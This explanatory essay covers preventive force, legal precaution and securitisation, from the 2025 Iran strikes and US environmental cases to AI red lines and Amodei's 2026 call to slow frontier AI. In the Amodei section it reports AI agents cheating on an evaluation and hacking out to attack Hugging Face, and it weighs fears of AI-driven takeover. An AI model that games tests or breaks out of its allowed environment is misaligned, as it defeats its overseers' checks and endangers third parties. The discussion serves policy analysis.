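The size of a risk does not determine when to act on it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a neighbour will attack next year. A strike today would certainly prevent the attack. In a month, the government will know whether the neighbour is planning to attack, and a strike would still have a 90% chance of working. If it waits and strikes only if the plan is real, its chance of being attacked is 2%, and it never bombs a neighbour that was planning nothing.

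Now suppose tonight is the last chance to strike. Waiting leaves the full 20% chance of being attacked, so the case for striking is much stronger, even though the original risk is the same. A test of risk therefore has to take into account any later opportunities to prevent an attack. But the deadline is not evidence that the neighbour is planning anything, so a strike tonight would still have an 80% chance of hitting a country that was never going to attack.

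### The strikes on Iran

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked more than 100 sites in Iran, including nuclear facilities, missile factories and command posts. On 22 June, the United States bombed the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

Israel defended its attack on Iran almost entirely as a last chance to act. In a letter to the United Nations, it called the operation a measure of last resort, prompted by a critical development in a covert nuclear weapons programme. It said diplomacy had proved ineffective and this was the "last window of opportunity" to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. It also said it was thwarting imminent Iranian attacks. L'Orient Today reported that the foreign minister, Gideon Saar, described the threat as "existential and imminent".

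The American case relied more on past events. In a letter to the United Nations dated 27 June 2025, the United States said that Iran and Israel were already in an international armed conflict, and cited the hundreds of ballistic missiles launched at Israel in 2024. It said that it had acted to defend Israel and to protect its own security, citizens and interests, after exhausting peaceful measures. A state that joins the defence in a war already in progress has less need to show that a new attack is imminent, but it still has to show that its own strikes were necessary and proportionate.

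Iran rejected both arguments. In its reply to the United Nations, it called the American claim of collective self-defence "legally unfounded" and pre-emptive self-defence a false pretence. It described the targets as civilian nuclear infrastructure. It also cited the Security Council resolution condemning Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor, as The New Region reported in *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025).

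Other states objected too. At the Security Council meeting after the Israeli attack, Algeria's representative said that the only thing pre-emptive action could prevent was peace, according to the United Nations' record. In Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran*, someone who had helped draft earlier American letters of this kind dismissed the new one as "legal lipstick".

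Bethlehem's factors give Israel's case mixed support. The pattern of attacks supports it most strongly, since Iran had fired missiles at Israel the year before and supported armed groups that fought it. The scale of the threat also supports it, because a nuclear attack could destroy a small country. The case for immediacy is much weaker. The closing window that Israel described was its chance to stop Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon, and Iran would still have had to decide to use one. Outsiders were least able to check how likely that decision was. O'Meara also notes that it is unclear whether the factors cover attacks by states, since Bethlehem wrote them for attacks by armed groups.

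O'Meara and Oakley would judge Israel's case differently. O'Meara rules out using force because a state might later acquire nuclear weapons, so for him the case would depend on Israel's claim that it was thwarting particular attacks. Oakley would ask whether Iran was close to strategic immunity and whether further talks had a realistic chance of success.

June 2025 may also not have been the last opportunity. In 2026, after a third round of indirect talks, new strikes on Iran brought the dispute back to the Security Council, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all parties to return to the negotiating table. Someone who accepts Israel's account can reply that the 2025 strikes created this later opportunity by setting the programme back. If so, a last chance can recur. Israel had also argued in 1981 that it would lose its chance to destroy the Osirak reactor once the reactor began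 operating.

Raine also points out that a successful strike reduces the threat but makes it harder to see how much of the threat remains. The attacker then knows less when deciding whether another strike is necessary.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. They expect rival states, which would have reason to fear either outcome, to sabotage any aggressive bid for dominance before it succeeds. The methods range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres.

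They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter states from making the attempt. To keep the arrangement stable, they suggest that states make clear how they would escalate and build data centres away from cities.

This is mainly a prediction about what states would do, and a government could act on it even if it had no legal right to. If it wanted a legal defence, it would need an argument like Oakley's about strategic immunity, since a rival with superintelligence might be able to block any later sabotage. O'Meara's test would not allow an armed attack on a data centre merely because the owner might become dominant. Covert interference with a training run raises different legal questions, because it may not amount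 to a use of force.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. A nuclear programme has physical stages that outsiders can sometimes observe, such as loading fuel into a reactor. AI developers improve their systems through larger training runs, better methods and more computing power when the system is in use, and no one knows which improvement would give its owner a decisive lead. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry especially about AI that speeds up its own development by doing AI research. But a company can hand over its research to AI one task at a time, so that the danger doesn't begin on any single day.

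A government that wants to be sure of acting in time has to plan for the earliest date the threat could arrive. If a rival could gain a decisive lead at any time between one year and ten years from now, and sabotage takes a year, the government would have to start today. Its rival could make the same calculation. Both would then have a reason to attack early, creating the kind of instability that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent.

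A defender of the strategy could answer that an unclear limit also deters, because a cautious state will stay well away from it. That works only if the state can stay away without giving up much. When ordinary commercial progress leads in the same direction as a bid for dominance, a company may cross a rival state's limit through routine work.

Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. If the attacker wrecks a data centre, the developer may still have copies of its model elsewhere, and its researchers will remember their methods. The attacker could face the same decision again within months, against a rival that has learned to hide its work.

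Some AI dangers have a clear last moment for preventing harm, such as just before a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer chooses the date, and if it must announce the release in advance, a regulator can act before then without resorting to sabotage.

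## The case for acting on a present risk of grave but distant harm

A worker who breathes in asbestos dust today may develop cancer thirty years from now, but the risk begins as soon as the fibres reach the lungs. Many regulators and courts think such a present risk can justify action by itself. They consider how grave the harm would be, how good the evidence is and what the remedy would cost, but they don't require the government to show that the harm is near or that the last chance to prevent it is about to pass. American judges worked out much of this reasoning in the 1970s, in disputes over pesticides and petrol.

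### Pesticides and the "imminent hazard"

In December 1970, the Environmental Defense Fund, a non-profit, asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to take the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin off the market. Dieldrin persists in the environment and collects in body fat, and high-dose animal tests had raised fears of cancer. The law then let the EPA move to cancel a pesticide's registration whenever there was a substantial question about its safety. But the manufacturer could demand expert reviews and hearings, which were likely to take more than a year. To suspend sales in the meantime, the EPA had to find an "imminent hazard to the public".

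The EPA began to cancel the registrations but refused to suspend sales. It reasoned that farmers put most of the chemicals into the ground, where they would not spread far, and that use was already falling. The Fund went to court.

Leventhal (1972), writing for the court in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, warned against reserving "imminent hazard" for a crisis. A hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely during the year or two it would take to cancel the pesticide's registration. On this test, how far ahead the EPA should look depends on how long its own procedures take. If hearings took five years, a hazard four years away could also be imminent, because people would still be using the pesticide when the harm came.

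The judges did not order a suspension. The EPA had promised to weigh the pesticides' benefits against their dangers but then discussed only the dangers. Its own data suggested that farmers had no other way to control some twenty insects that attack corn, while the Fund argued that there were alternatives. The court told the EPA to reconsider its decision and explain it better. It also pointed out that the EPA could suspend some uses and allow others, or cap the amount farmers used.

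The dispute returned to the D.C. Circuit in *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975). According to the opinion, the EPA had refused a second time to order a suspension in December 1972. It reversed its decision only in August 1974, a year into the cancellation hearings, because of new evidence. This time the court upheld a suspension. The suspension came almost four years after the Fund's request, so even a generous definition of imminence had not produced quick action.

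### Lead in petrol

In 1973, the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in steps over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to control fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Manufacturers objected that the EPA had not proved that lead from cars had harmed anyone. They won before a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, but the full court ruled for the EPA by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

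The majority pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. A law against danger therefore allows a regulator to act before any harm occurs, even if none ever would. Ethyl, one of the manufacturers, replied that the harm should at least be probable. The majority refused to set a fixed probability, because either a small risk of great harm or a great risk of smaller harm could endanger the public.

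It relied on an earlier case about a mining company that was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns' drinking water. Nobody had shown that swallowing the fibres caused cancer, but the judges in that case thought doctors had reasonable grounds for concern. They ordered the company to stop, but gave it a reasonable time to do so because the risk was uncertain.

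In the lead case, the majority also explained why the EPA could not wait for proof. Cars had been emitting lead at the then-current rate for no more than 15 to 20 years, so nobody had yet breathed it at that level for a lifetime. Almost everyone breathed some lead, which left researchers without an unexposed group for comparison. People also took in lead from food and old paint, so it was hard to isolate the effect of petrol. And scientists could not ethically give people large doses to get an answer sooner.

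Regulating lead was also difficult because people absorbed it from several sources. If air and food each added 30 micrograms to every 100 grams of a person's blood, neither would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 could cause poisoning. A regulator who had to prove that each source was harmful by itself could not act against either.

The majority allowed the EPA to rely on trends, theoretical projections and imperfect data, but not on "hunches or wild guesses". Congress had required stronger evidence in another part of the same law, where the consequences were more disruptive. Before the EPA could list a pollutant for national air quality standards, it had to find an actual adverse effect on health, because the listing would force every state to meet those standards on a fixed timetable.

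Judge Wilkey, who wrote one of the dissents, assumed for the sake of argument that the EPA had read the law correctly, but he still thought its evidence was too weak. A scientist at the EPA had attributed only 3% of the difference in blood lead between cities and suburbs to lead in the air. The EPA also suspected that small children were swallowing lead from exhaust that had settled as dust. Wilkey doubted this, reasoning that children young enough to eat dirt seldom play in busy streets. He also complained that many of the studies had reached the EPA less than sixty days before its decision, which gave opponents no proper chance to challenge them.

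He said the EPA could still regulate lead later if it found better evidence. He and the majority therefore disagreed mainly about how much evidence a regulator needs before acting on a risk.

### A present threat with a later impact

The US Supreme Court considered a similar phrase, "imminent and substantial endangerment", in a case about a Kentucky Fried Chicken restaurant in Los Angeles. In 1988, the restaurant's owner, KFC Western, found petroleum in the soil and spent $211,000 removing it. Three years later, it sued the previous owners for the money under a federal hazardous waste law.

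In *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996), Justice O'Connor ruled against KFC for a unanimous Supreme Court. The law allowed private suits over waste that "may present" an imminent danger, but the soil in this case was already clean. O'Connor first quoted a dictionary that defined "imminent" as threatening to occur immediately. She then adopted a lower court's more flexible explanation, that the threat must be "present now" though its impact may come later. A leaking barrel above a town's water supply could meet this test years before anyone fell ill.

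European human rights law has a comparable test, which requires governments to take reasonable steps to protect people from a "real and immediate risk" to their lives. The European Court of Human Rights set out this wording in 1998, in a case about whether British police should have stopped a teacher who became obsessed with a pupil and killed the boy's father. In such a case, "immediate" might seem to mean within days or weeks.

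In December 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a risk is immediate if it directly threatens the people concerned, even if the harm will take decades to arrive. The environmental group Urgenda had sued the Dutch state, and lower courts had ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The Supreme Court upheld the order, reasoning that a sufficiently genuine possibility of dangerous climate change required the state to take suitable measures.

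This is a much lower standard than the near-certainty that the International Court of Justice required in the Danube dams case. But the courts were answering different questions, because Hungary wanted an excuse for breaking a treaty, whereas Urgenda wanted the Dutch government to fulfil a duty to its own residents. The evidence was also stronger in the Dutch case, since the government accepted the science of climate change.

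The government also argued that Dutch emissions were too small a share of the world's total to matter. The court answered that every country must do its part, and that every reduction helps. This reasoning works well for carbon dioxide, because a tonne the Netherlands does not emit stays out of the air, provided nobody else emits more as a result. The reasoning is weaker where one party's restraint mainly allows a competitor to get ahead.

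### Weak and strong precaution

The judges in the lead and Urgenda cases linked their reasoning to precaution, and the Dutch court referred explicitly to the precautionary principle. The principle has several versions, with very different requirements.

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, is a well-known weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not require governments to act, and it allows them to reject a measure that costs too much.

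Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require action or put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature says that an activity should not go ahead when people do not fully understand its possible harmful effects. In 1998, scientists and activists meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, agreed that the proponent of an activity should bear the burden of proof.

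At the dam with the suspect concrete, the weak version allows the town to keep the reservoir half empty for now. The strong version forbids the owner to fill it until he has shown that the concrete is sound. If nobody has a good test for the concrete, the reservoir could stay half empty permanently.

In February 2000, the European Commission published guidance on when the European Union should use the principle. Officials first need a scientific evaluation that identifies a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Any measure they then choose should meet six conditions:

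- It is proportionate to the level of protection they want.
- It treats comparable situations alike.
- It is consistent with measures they have taken in similar cases.
- They have examined the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.
- They review it as new evidence appears.
- It makes clear who has to produce the missing evidence.

The Commission added that a total ban might be disproportionate, and that a measure should not aim for zero risk. Its conditions make precaution similar to the approach in the American cases. In the case about lead, the EPA considered alternatives and chose a gradual reduction. The last two conditions help to stop a temporary ban from becoming permanent because nobody is looking for better evidence.

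### Risks on both sides

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the strong principle, notably in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A government that bans nuclear power to avoid accidents may end up burning more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. A government that delays a new drug until it is certain the drug is safe may let patients die whom the drug could have saved. If any possible serious harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it.

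Sunstein thought that people miss this because they tend to worry about dangers that are new or easy to picture, such as a reactor accident, and to overlook the damage that familiar alternatives do. The principle's advice then appears clear but depends on which risk someone happened to think of first.

Sunstein's objection is much less effective against weak versions of the precautionary principle. The Rio wording calls for cost-effective measures, and the Commission wanted officials to compare acting with not acting. Sunstein accepted that weak versions are sensible, but thought they said little that anyone would deny. He may have been too dismissive, since the lead manufacturers had challenged this kind of reasoning by asking a court to require proof of actual harm.

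Some defenders of the precautionary principle limit it to catastrophic harms. Sunstein himself supported special precautions against catastrophes, particularly where nobody can assign reliable probabilities. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more exact version. It says decision-makers should focus on avoiding the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, when the alternatives could lead to an unacceptable result, and when they care relatively little about what they might gain by taking the risk. The bad outcomes must also be realistic, not merely imaginable.

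Limiting the principle in this way makes it less likely to forbid everything, but precautions against one catastrophe can still conflict with precautions against another. Gardiner's condition about gains is also hard to meet whenever a risky technology might save many lives.

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answered Sunstein in 2015 by requiring consistency, meaning that a government may not use a version of the principle to justify a measure that the same version would forbid. Someone might object, for instance, that a carbon tax could conceivably cause an economic collapse. If conceivable harms count, the principle forbids both the tax and the emissions. If harms count only when there is a plausible scientific account of how they would happen, climate change still qualifies but a collapse caused by a modest tax probably does not, so the government can use this stricter standard to support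 the tax. If several measures pass, Steel would choose the least costly.

This is a good answer to the claim that the principle always contradicts itself, but it doesn't help when both the danger and the remedy carry serious, well-supported risks. A government then has to compare what it would lose by acting too early with what it would lose by acting too late.

### Red lines for AI

Some proposals would forbid certain AI systems or uses outright, setting limits that supporters call red lines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) connects these limits with the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable and prohibit them instead of managing them. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, called on governments to agree on international red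 lines for AI by the end of 2026. Candidates for prohibition include letting AI control nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission.

A red line need not be precautionary. Governments banned chemical weapons after armies had used them and their effects were well known. A person might also oppose letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, however reliable it is, because they think a human should bear responsibility for that decision.

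In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement whose reasoning is closer to strong precaution. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The ban would stay in place until supporters of superintelligence had made their case, without opponents having to show that it would cause a disaster.

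Supporters of such a ban can cite experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI. He has put the chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. If a regulator accepted that figure, the reasoning in the lead case would support action, since even a much smaller risk of losing everyone would be grave. But Hinton's figure is a personal judgement, and Jackson and colleagues report that researchers have only limited methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios. A regulator would have to explain what evidence, beyond guesswork, supported its view of the risk.

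Sunstein's objection also applies to a ban on superintelligence, which could delay cures for fatal diseases and cause a country that obeyed it to fall behind one that did not. An international ban would reduce the risk of falling behind if governments could check that others were complying. But it could still delay cures, so its supporters have to argue that the danger of superintelligence outweighs the lives that faster progress might save.

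### The call to pace the frontier

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

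Amodei's other reason was that a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*, the agents hacked their way online while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was minimal, but Amodei thought a more capable group with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

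He worried that within six to twelve months, between March and September 2027, such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His estimate concerns what AI agents could do by then, not how likely they are to do it, and it assumes that developers will not have corrected the agents' faults or improved the defences against them.

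Amodei did not want to stop AI development. He proposed three steps:

- Leading companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this straight away.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking that they comply.

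Amodei's argument is only partly precautionary, because it depends on what people could do with extra time as well as on the size of the risk. He wanted action against a plausible catastrophe without waiting for proof that it would happen. But a strong precautionary principle would have supported a slowdown in 2023, when more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a pause, and Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then. The models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argues, researchers could use an extra year or two to make AI much safer.

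Several of his rivals agreed in general terms. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the industry needed to pace frontier development and that his company would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it the right path, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

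Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk soon qualified his statement, saying he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Doing so would limit misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test.

Others in the industry rejected the idea. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, dismissed the risks as overblown. David Sacks, formerly President Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks said a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei had argued that one company's restraint would not be enough,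 since the others could carry on.

Trump refused to support a slowdown, mainly because of China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, and he wanted the United States to keep its lead. He also called the warnings a hoax and said robots were not going to take over the world. He found it suspicious that business leaders were asking for regulation that he thought could bankrupt them. Even so, his administration had intervened in June 2026, when it banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity protections.

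Trump offered little evidence for the claim that the danger is a hoax. Even if Amodei's motives were commercial, the attack on Hugging Face still happened. The argument about China is more serious because it is a version of Sunstein's objection: a slowdown that let an authoritarian government take the lead could itself cause grave harm. Amodei accepts that such a lead would be dangerous. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft, so that the United States would keep its lead during a slowdown. Whether this would work depends on how large the lead is and how well the restrictions and protections work.

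On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei and Musk, signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies promised internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that for now nobody can enforce the promises in court, although Trump called the accord "morally binding". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the text leaves open the possibility of making them law.

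The accord included outside evaluation, which was close to Amodei's first step, but it set no limit on the pace of development. Amodei (2026) returned to that subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again rejected a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, test their models and admit outside evaluators. The law would also slow progress at the frontier and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

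## The case for keeping developing threats in ordinary politics

Most of the law that Amodei outlined in November 2026 would be ordinary in another industry. Governments already make drug companies and aircraft manufacturers test their products and report the results. People who want to keep developing threats in ordinary politics would start with measures like these, together with public information, budgets and preparation for emergencies. They may accept that a danger is grave and calls for early action, but they worry about emergency powers, which governments don't always give back.

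Rita Floyd, the security scholar who developed the theory of just securitisation, thinks emergency measures are sometimes right, but her account of when to use them gives ordinary politics an important role.

### Floyd's conditions for emergency measures

Floyd set out her theory in a 2019 book, *The Morality of Security*. It borrows from the just war tradition, a centuries-old body of thought about when war is justified. In 2022, a journal published a debate about the book. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, lists five conditions that a government or other group must meet before it starts emergency measures:

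- There is a real threat to the survival or essential character of something, and the threat is likely enough.
- The thing under threat deserves protection. People always do, but a state or an ecosystem does so only if it serves basic human needs.
- Those who act sincerely intend to protect it.
- They can expect the measures to do more good than harm.
- They judge that the measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

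Floyd calls a threat "real" if the available evidence supports it, since nobody can be sure of the facts until afterwards. The threat need not be lethal. A faction trying to turn a democracy into a dictatorship threatens the country's essential character even if nobody dies.

Unlike the Copenhagen School, Floyd does not require an audience to agree. In her view, the governor in the dam example could be right to seize cement even if the assembly voted against it. She thinks the conditions about sincerity and what deserves protection already rule out leaders who act for their own benefit. Her argument therefore relies heavily on sincerity, which is hard for outsiders to check.

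If all five conditions are met, a government is permitted to act but not obliged to. Floyd made the conditions strict because she wanted fewer emergencies, and she accepted that no real case might ever have met them.

### When permission becomes a duty

Floyd (2024) argues in *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* that a government usually has a duty to use emergency measures only after it has tried workable, less harmful measures at least once and they have failed. Until then, a government that meets the other conditions may use emergency measures but does no wrong by choosing ordinary ones. It can't simply do nothing, because she thinks a real threat of this kind always obliges somebody to respond.

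It seems odd that a government may decline to use emergency measures if they are the best way to save people. Floyd replies that a forecast of what will work is weaker evidence than a trial. A forecast is enough to permit emergency measures, but she thinks it is too weak to override the value of letting those responsible choose how to respond, and that failed trials provide the extra certainty needed.

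She also argues on practical grounds that ordinary measures may shrink a threat even if they don't remove it. Suppose a government faces ten threats and has the money and staff for only five emergency responses. Ordinary measures might deal with several of the ten, and the government would learn which of the others most needed emergency action. A duty to take emergency action earlier would also clash more often with the government's duty to protect civil liberties.

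Her argument from evidence is stronger than her argument from choice. People have a good claim to choose freely when they risk their own lives, but a government that chooses to wait is mostly risking other people's lives.

Floyd makes an exception when a government already has good evidence that the alternatives won't work. If ballistic missiles are on their way, it is too late to try diplomacy, and a government that can shoot them down must do so. She adds that modelling can sometimes replace a trial, for instance in judging whether a new vaccine will succeed.

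Floyd therefore gives ordinary politics only qualified support. She allows a government to use emergency measures before it has tried anything else, provided it has compared the options and meets her other conditions. Someone who wants a firm rule that ordinary law comes first needs a stricter theory than hers.

### How long to try ordinary measures

Floyd calls the right length for a trial of ordinary measures the "sufficient-time gap". It has to be long enough to tell whether they work, and short enough that waiting doesn't needlessly endanger people. She illustrates it with invented cases.

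In one example, an unusually severe outbreak of dengue fever, which mosquitoes spread, is killing children in the fictional country of Gabenia. The government could take ordinary measures, such as handing out nets and insect repellent and teaching people to seal water containers so that mosquitoes can't breed in them. Emergency measures might include curfews, compulsory vaccination and sending soldiers to spray insecticide. Health officials should be able to see within days or weeks whether new infections are falling. If they are not, the ordinary measures have failed.

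Another case is set in January 2037, after climate change has caused two wars and an epidemic that together killed 200,000 people. Ordinary politics in this case resembles the Paris climate agreement, under which countries set their own targets and press one another to meet them. The emergency alternative is a binding global regime with heavy sanctions and police powers to check how people use energy. Floyd thinks it could take "months, a year, 18 months or more" to tell whether ordinary measures had failed. Officials would have to collect data from many countries, and a warm winter or a recession could cut emissions for a while even if the policy was useless.

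Other cases are harder to measure. For terrorism, Floyd would count attacks, including those the police foil, but nobody knows how many plots remain undiscovered.

She looks for a general formula for how long governments should try ordinary measures, and rejects the obvious candidates. She argues that deadly threats do not justify a shorter trial, because the scale of the harm was already considered in deciding whether to permit emergency measures. Allowing more time when there is somebody to negotiate with does not work for lone terrorists, whom the authorities usually cannot identify until they strike. She saves some time by letting governments try several ordinary measures at once, without inventing new ones.

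A useful trial has to run until results appear, which may be after the last effective moment. In Floyd's election interference case, a hostile state is spreading false stories two months before a vote. If opinion polls can show within three weeks whether a public information campaign is working, the government has time to try it and, if it fails, do something more drastic. If the government needs six months of data, the election will be over before anyone knows whether the campaign worked.

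Floyd's missile exception applies only if the government already knows that ordinary measures won't work. When nobody knows whether they will work and there is too little time to find out, emergency measures may be permissible but are not a duty.

A government and its critics may also disagree about whether the trial has gone on long enough. Floyd would settle this by asking what a reasonable person would conclude. The government should publicly set out and weigh the evidence and reasons for and against emergency action. She also wants states to record which measures they tried against which threats and for how long, so that past cases can guide later ones, as precedents do in English law.

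Requiring the government to give its reasons in public would expose some weak cases. But the government would still weigh those reasons itself, and there may be few useful precedents for a new kind of threat.

### Objections to the theory

The criminologist Ian Loader doubted that leaders in a crisis would stop to consult Floyd's conditions. Gathering evidence and comparing options takes time, and leaders usually justify emergency measures by saying they have no time. Floyd replied that in Britain, during the coronavirus pandemic, two weeks passed between the prime minister's request that people with symptoms stay at home and the legal start of the lockdown. She also pointed out that governments try hard to justify their wars in moral and legal terms, which helps others hold them to account. These are fair replies for a threat that takes weeks to develop, but two weeks is still very little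 time to try an alternative and see it fail.

Loader also complained that Floyd had almost entirely overlooked ordinary politics. He thought limits on emergency measures would achieve little unless democratic institutions could handle danger and public anxiety well enough to make such measures less tempting.

Floyd's theory covers only exceptional measures. The legal scholar Fiona de Londras feared that it would therefore leave out one of the largest security projects of the century, the UN's response to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Floyd conceded the point. Seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. Later resolutions required states to collect airline passenger data and build biometric databases. These laws have no end date, and many no longer look exceptional.

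Paul Roe, another security scholar, observed that a legislature can debate a bill at length and still pass a cruel law. Floyd accepted this but said the process was still ordinary politics, not securitisation, because nobody had presented the issue as a threat to survival. Her definition holds, but Roe's observation still matters to anyone who prefers ordinary politics because they expect it to do less harm.

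The philosopher Jessica Wolfendale objected to the condition about success. Enslaved people in the Americas rose up with almost no hope of winning, and most people now admire them. Floyd replied that the condition is relative, so even a desperate measure can meet it if every alternative is worse.

### Threats and risks

Roe also thought that Floyd's idea of security was too narrow. If young people are burgling houses, the police can try to remove the threat directly by arresting them, but there are also indirect responses. Residents can fit alarms, and the town can open a youth centre that teaches skills for work.

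Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, draws a related distinction between threats, which directly cause harm, and risks, which lie in the conditions that make harm possible. Officials who see a threat try to defend against it, often by exceptional means, whereas those who see a risk try to change the conditions through long-term, precautionary governance. At the dam, officials might treat the spreading crack as a threat and send in the army to seal it. If they treated flooding as a risk, they might inspect all dams more often and stop people from building houses in the valley.

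Some scholars argued that risk was the new form of security, which made exceptional measures permanent and extended them to hypothetical dangers. Corry disagreed, and described the politics of risk as separate from the politics of security, with its own advantages and dangers.

Swedish climate policy is an example. The Stockholm Environment Institute reports that extreme weather in 2005 led Sweden to start treating climate adaptation as a question of risk. In 2018, Sweden adopted a national strategy that presents climate change as a risk the country can control by adapting.

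The line between risk management and exceptional measures isn't always clear, as William Clapton points out in Faculti's *the exceptionalism of risk trumps wall and travel ban* (2022). A government could describe a ban on travellers from certain countries as risk management, even though the people it turns away would find it exceptional. Risk management can also go on indefinitely, because a threat may end when an enemy gives up, but some conditions that make harm possible will always exist.

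### How American institutions talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, used Corry's distinction to study 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They labelled passages by theme and counted how often each theme appeared.

The government texts differed sharply. The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentions China 696 times. About 11% of the report's labels concerned militarisation and 3% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were about 2% and 20%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells judge that the commission's report treats AI as a matter of threats and Biden's order treats it as a matter of risk. Only two of the 25 texts came closer to ordinary politics.

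Technical experts more often described a danger to humanity as a whole. In 2023, for example, the American non-profit Center for AI Safety issued a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The counts describe the language of a small set of texts that the researchers chose, and they can't show that the language changed any policy. Some important measures don't need the language of survival. Biden's order, for example, required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results, much as other industries do. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a government would probably have to securitise AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of ability. Whether ordinary politics is enough therefore depends partly on which of these measures are needed to address the danger.

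### The argument over *Situational Awareness*

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence was coming soon and wanted a large US government project to build it before China did. "Superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win," he wrote. The essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times.

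Critics said that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he described. If leaders believe that their country's survival depends on winning, they will find it hard to slow down even with a comfortable lead. They may also move the work into secret programs, where outsiders can't question its safety, and might even provoke a rival into attacking first. The critics also complained that Aschenbrenner had dismissed the idea of a pause in a few words.

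The political scientist Nathan Sears studied past attempts to treat dangers such as nuclear weapons as threats to all humanity. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, he found that these attempts failed mainly because rivalry led the great powers to put national security first.

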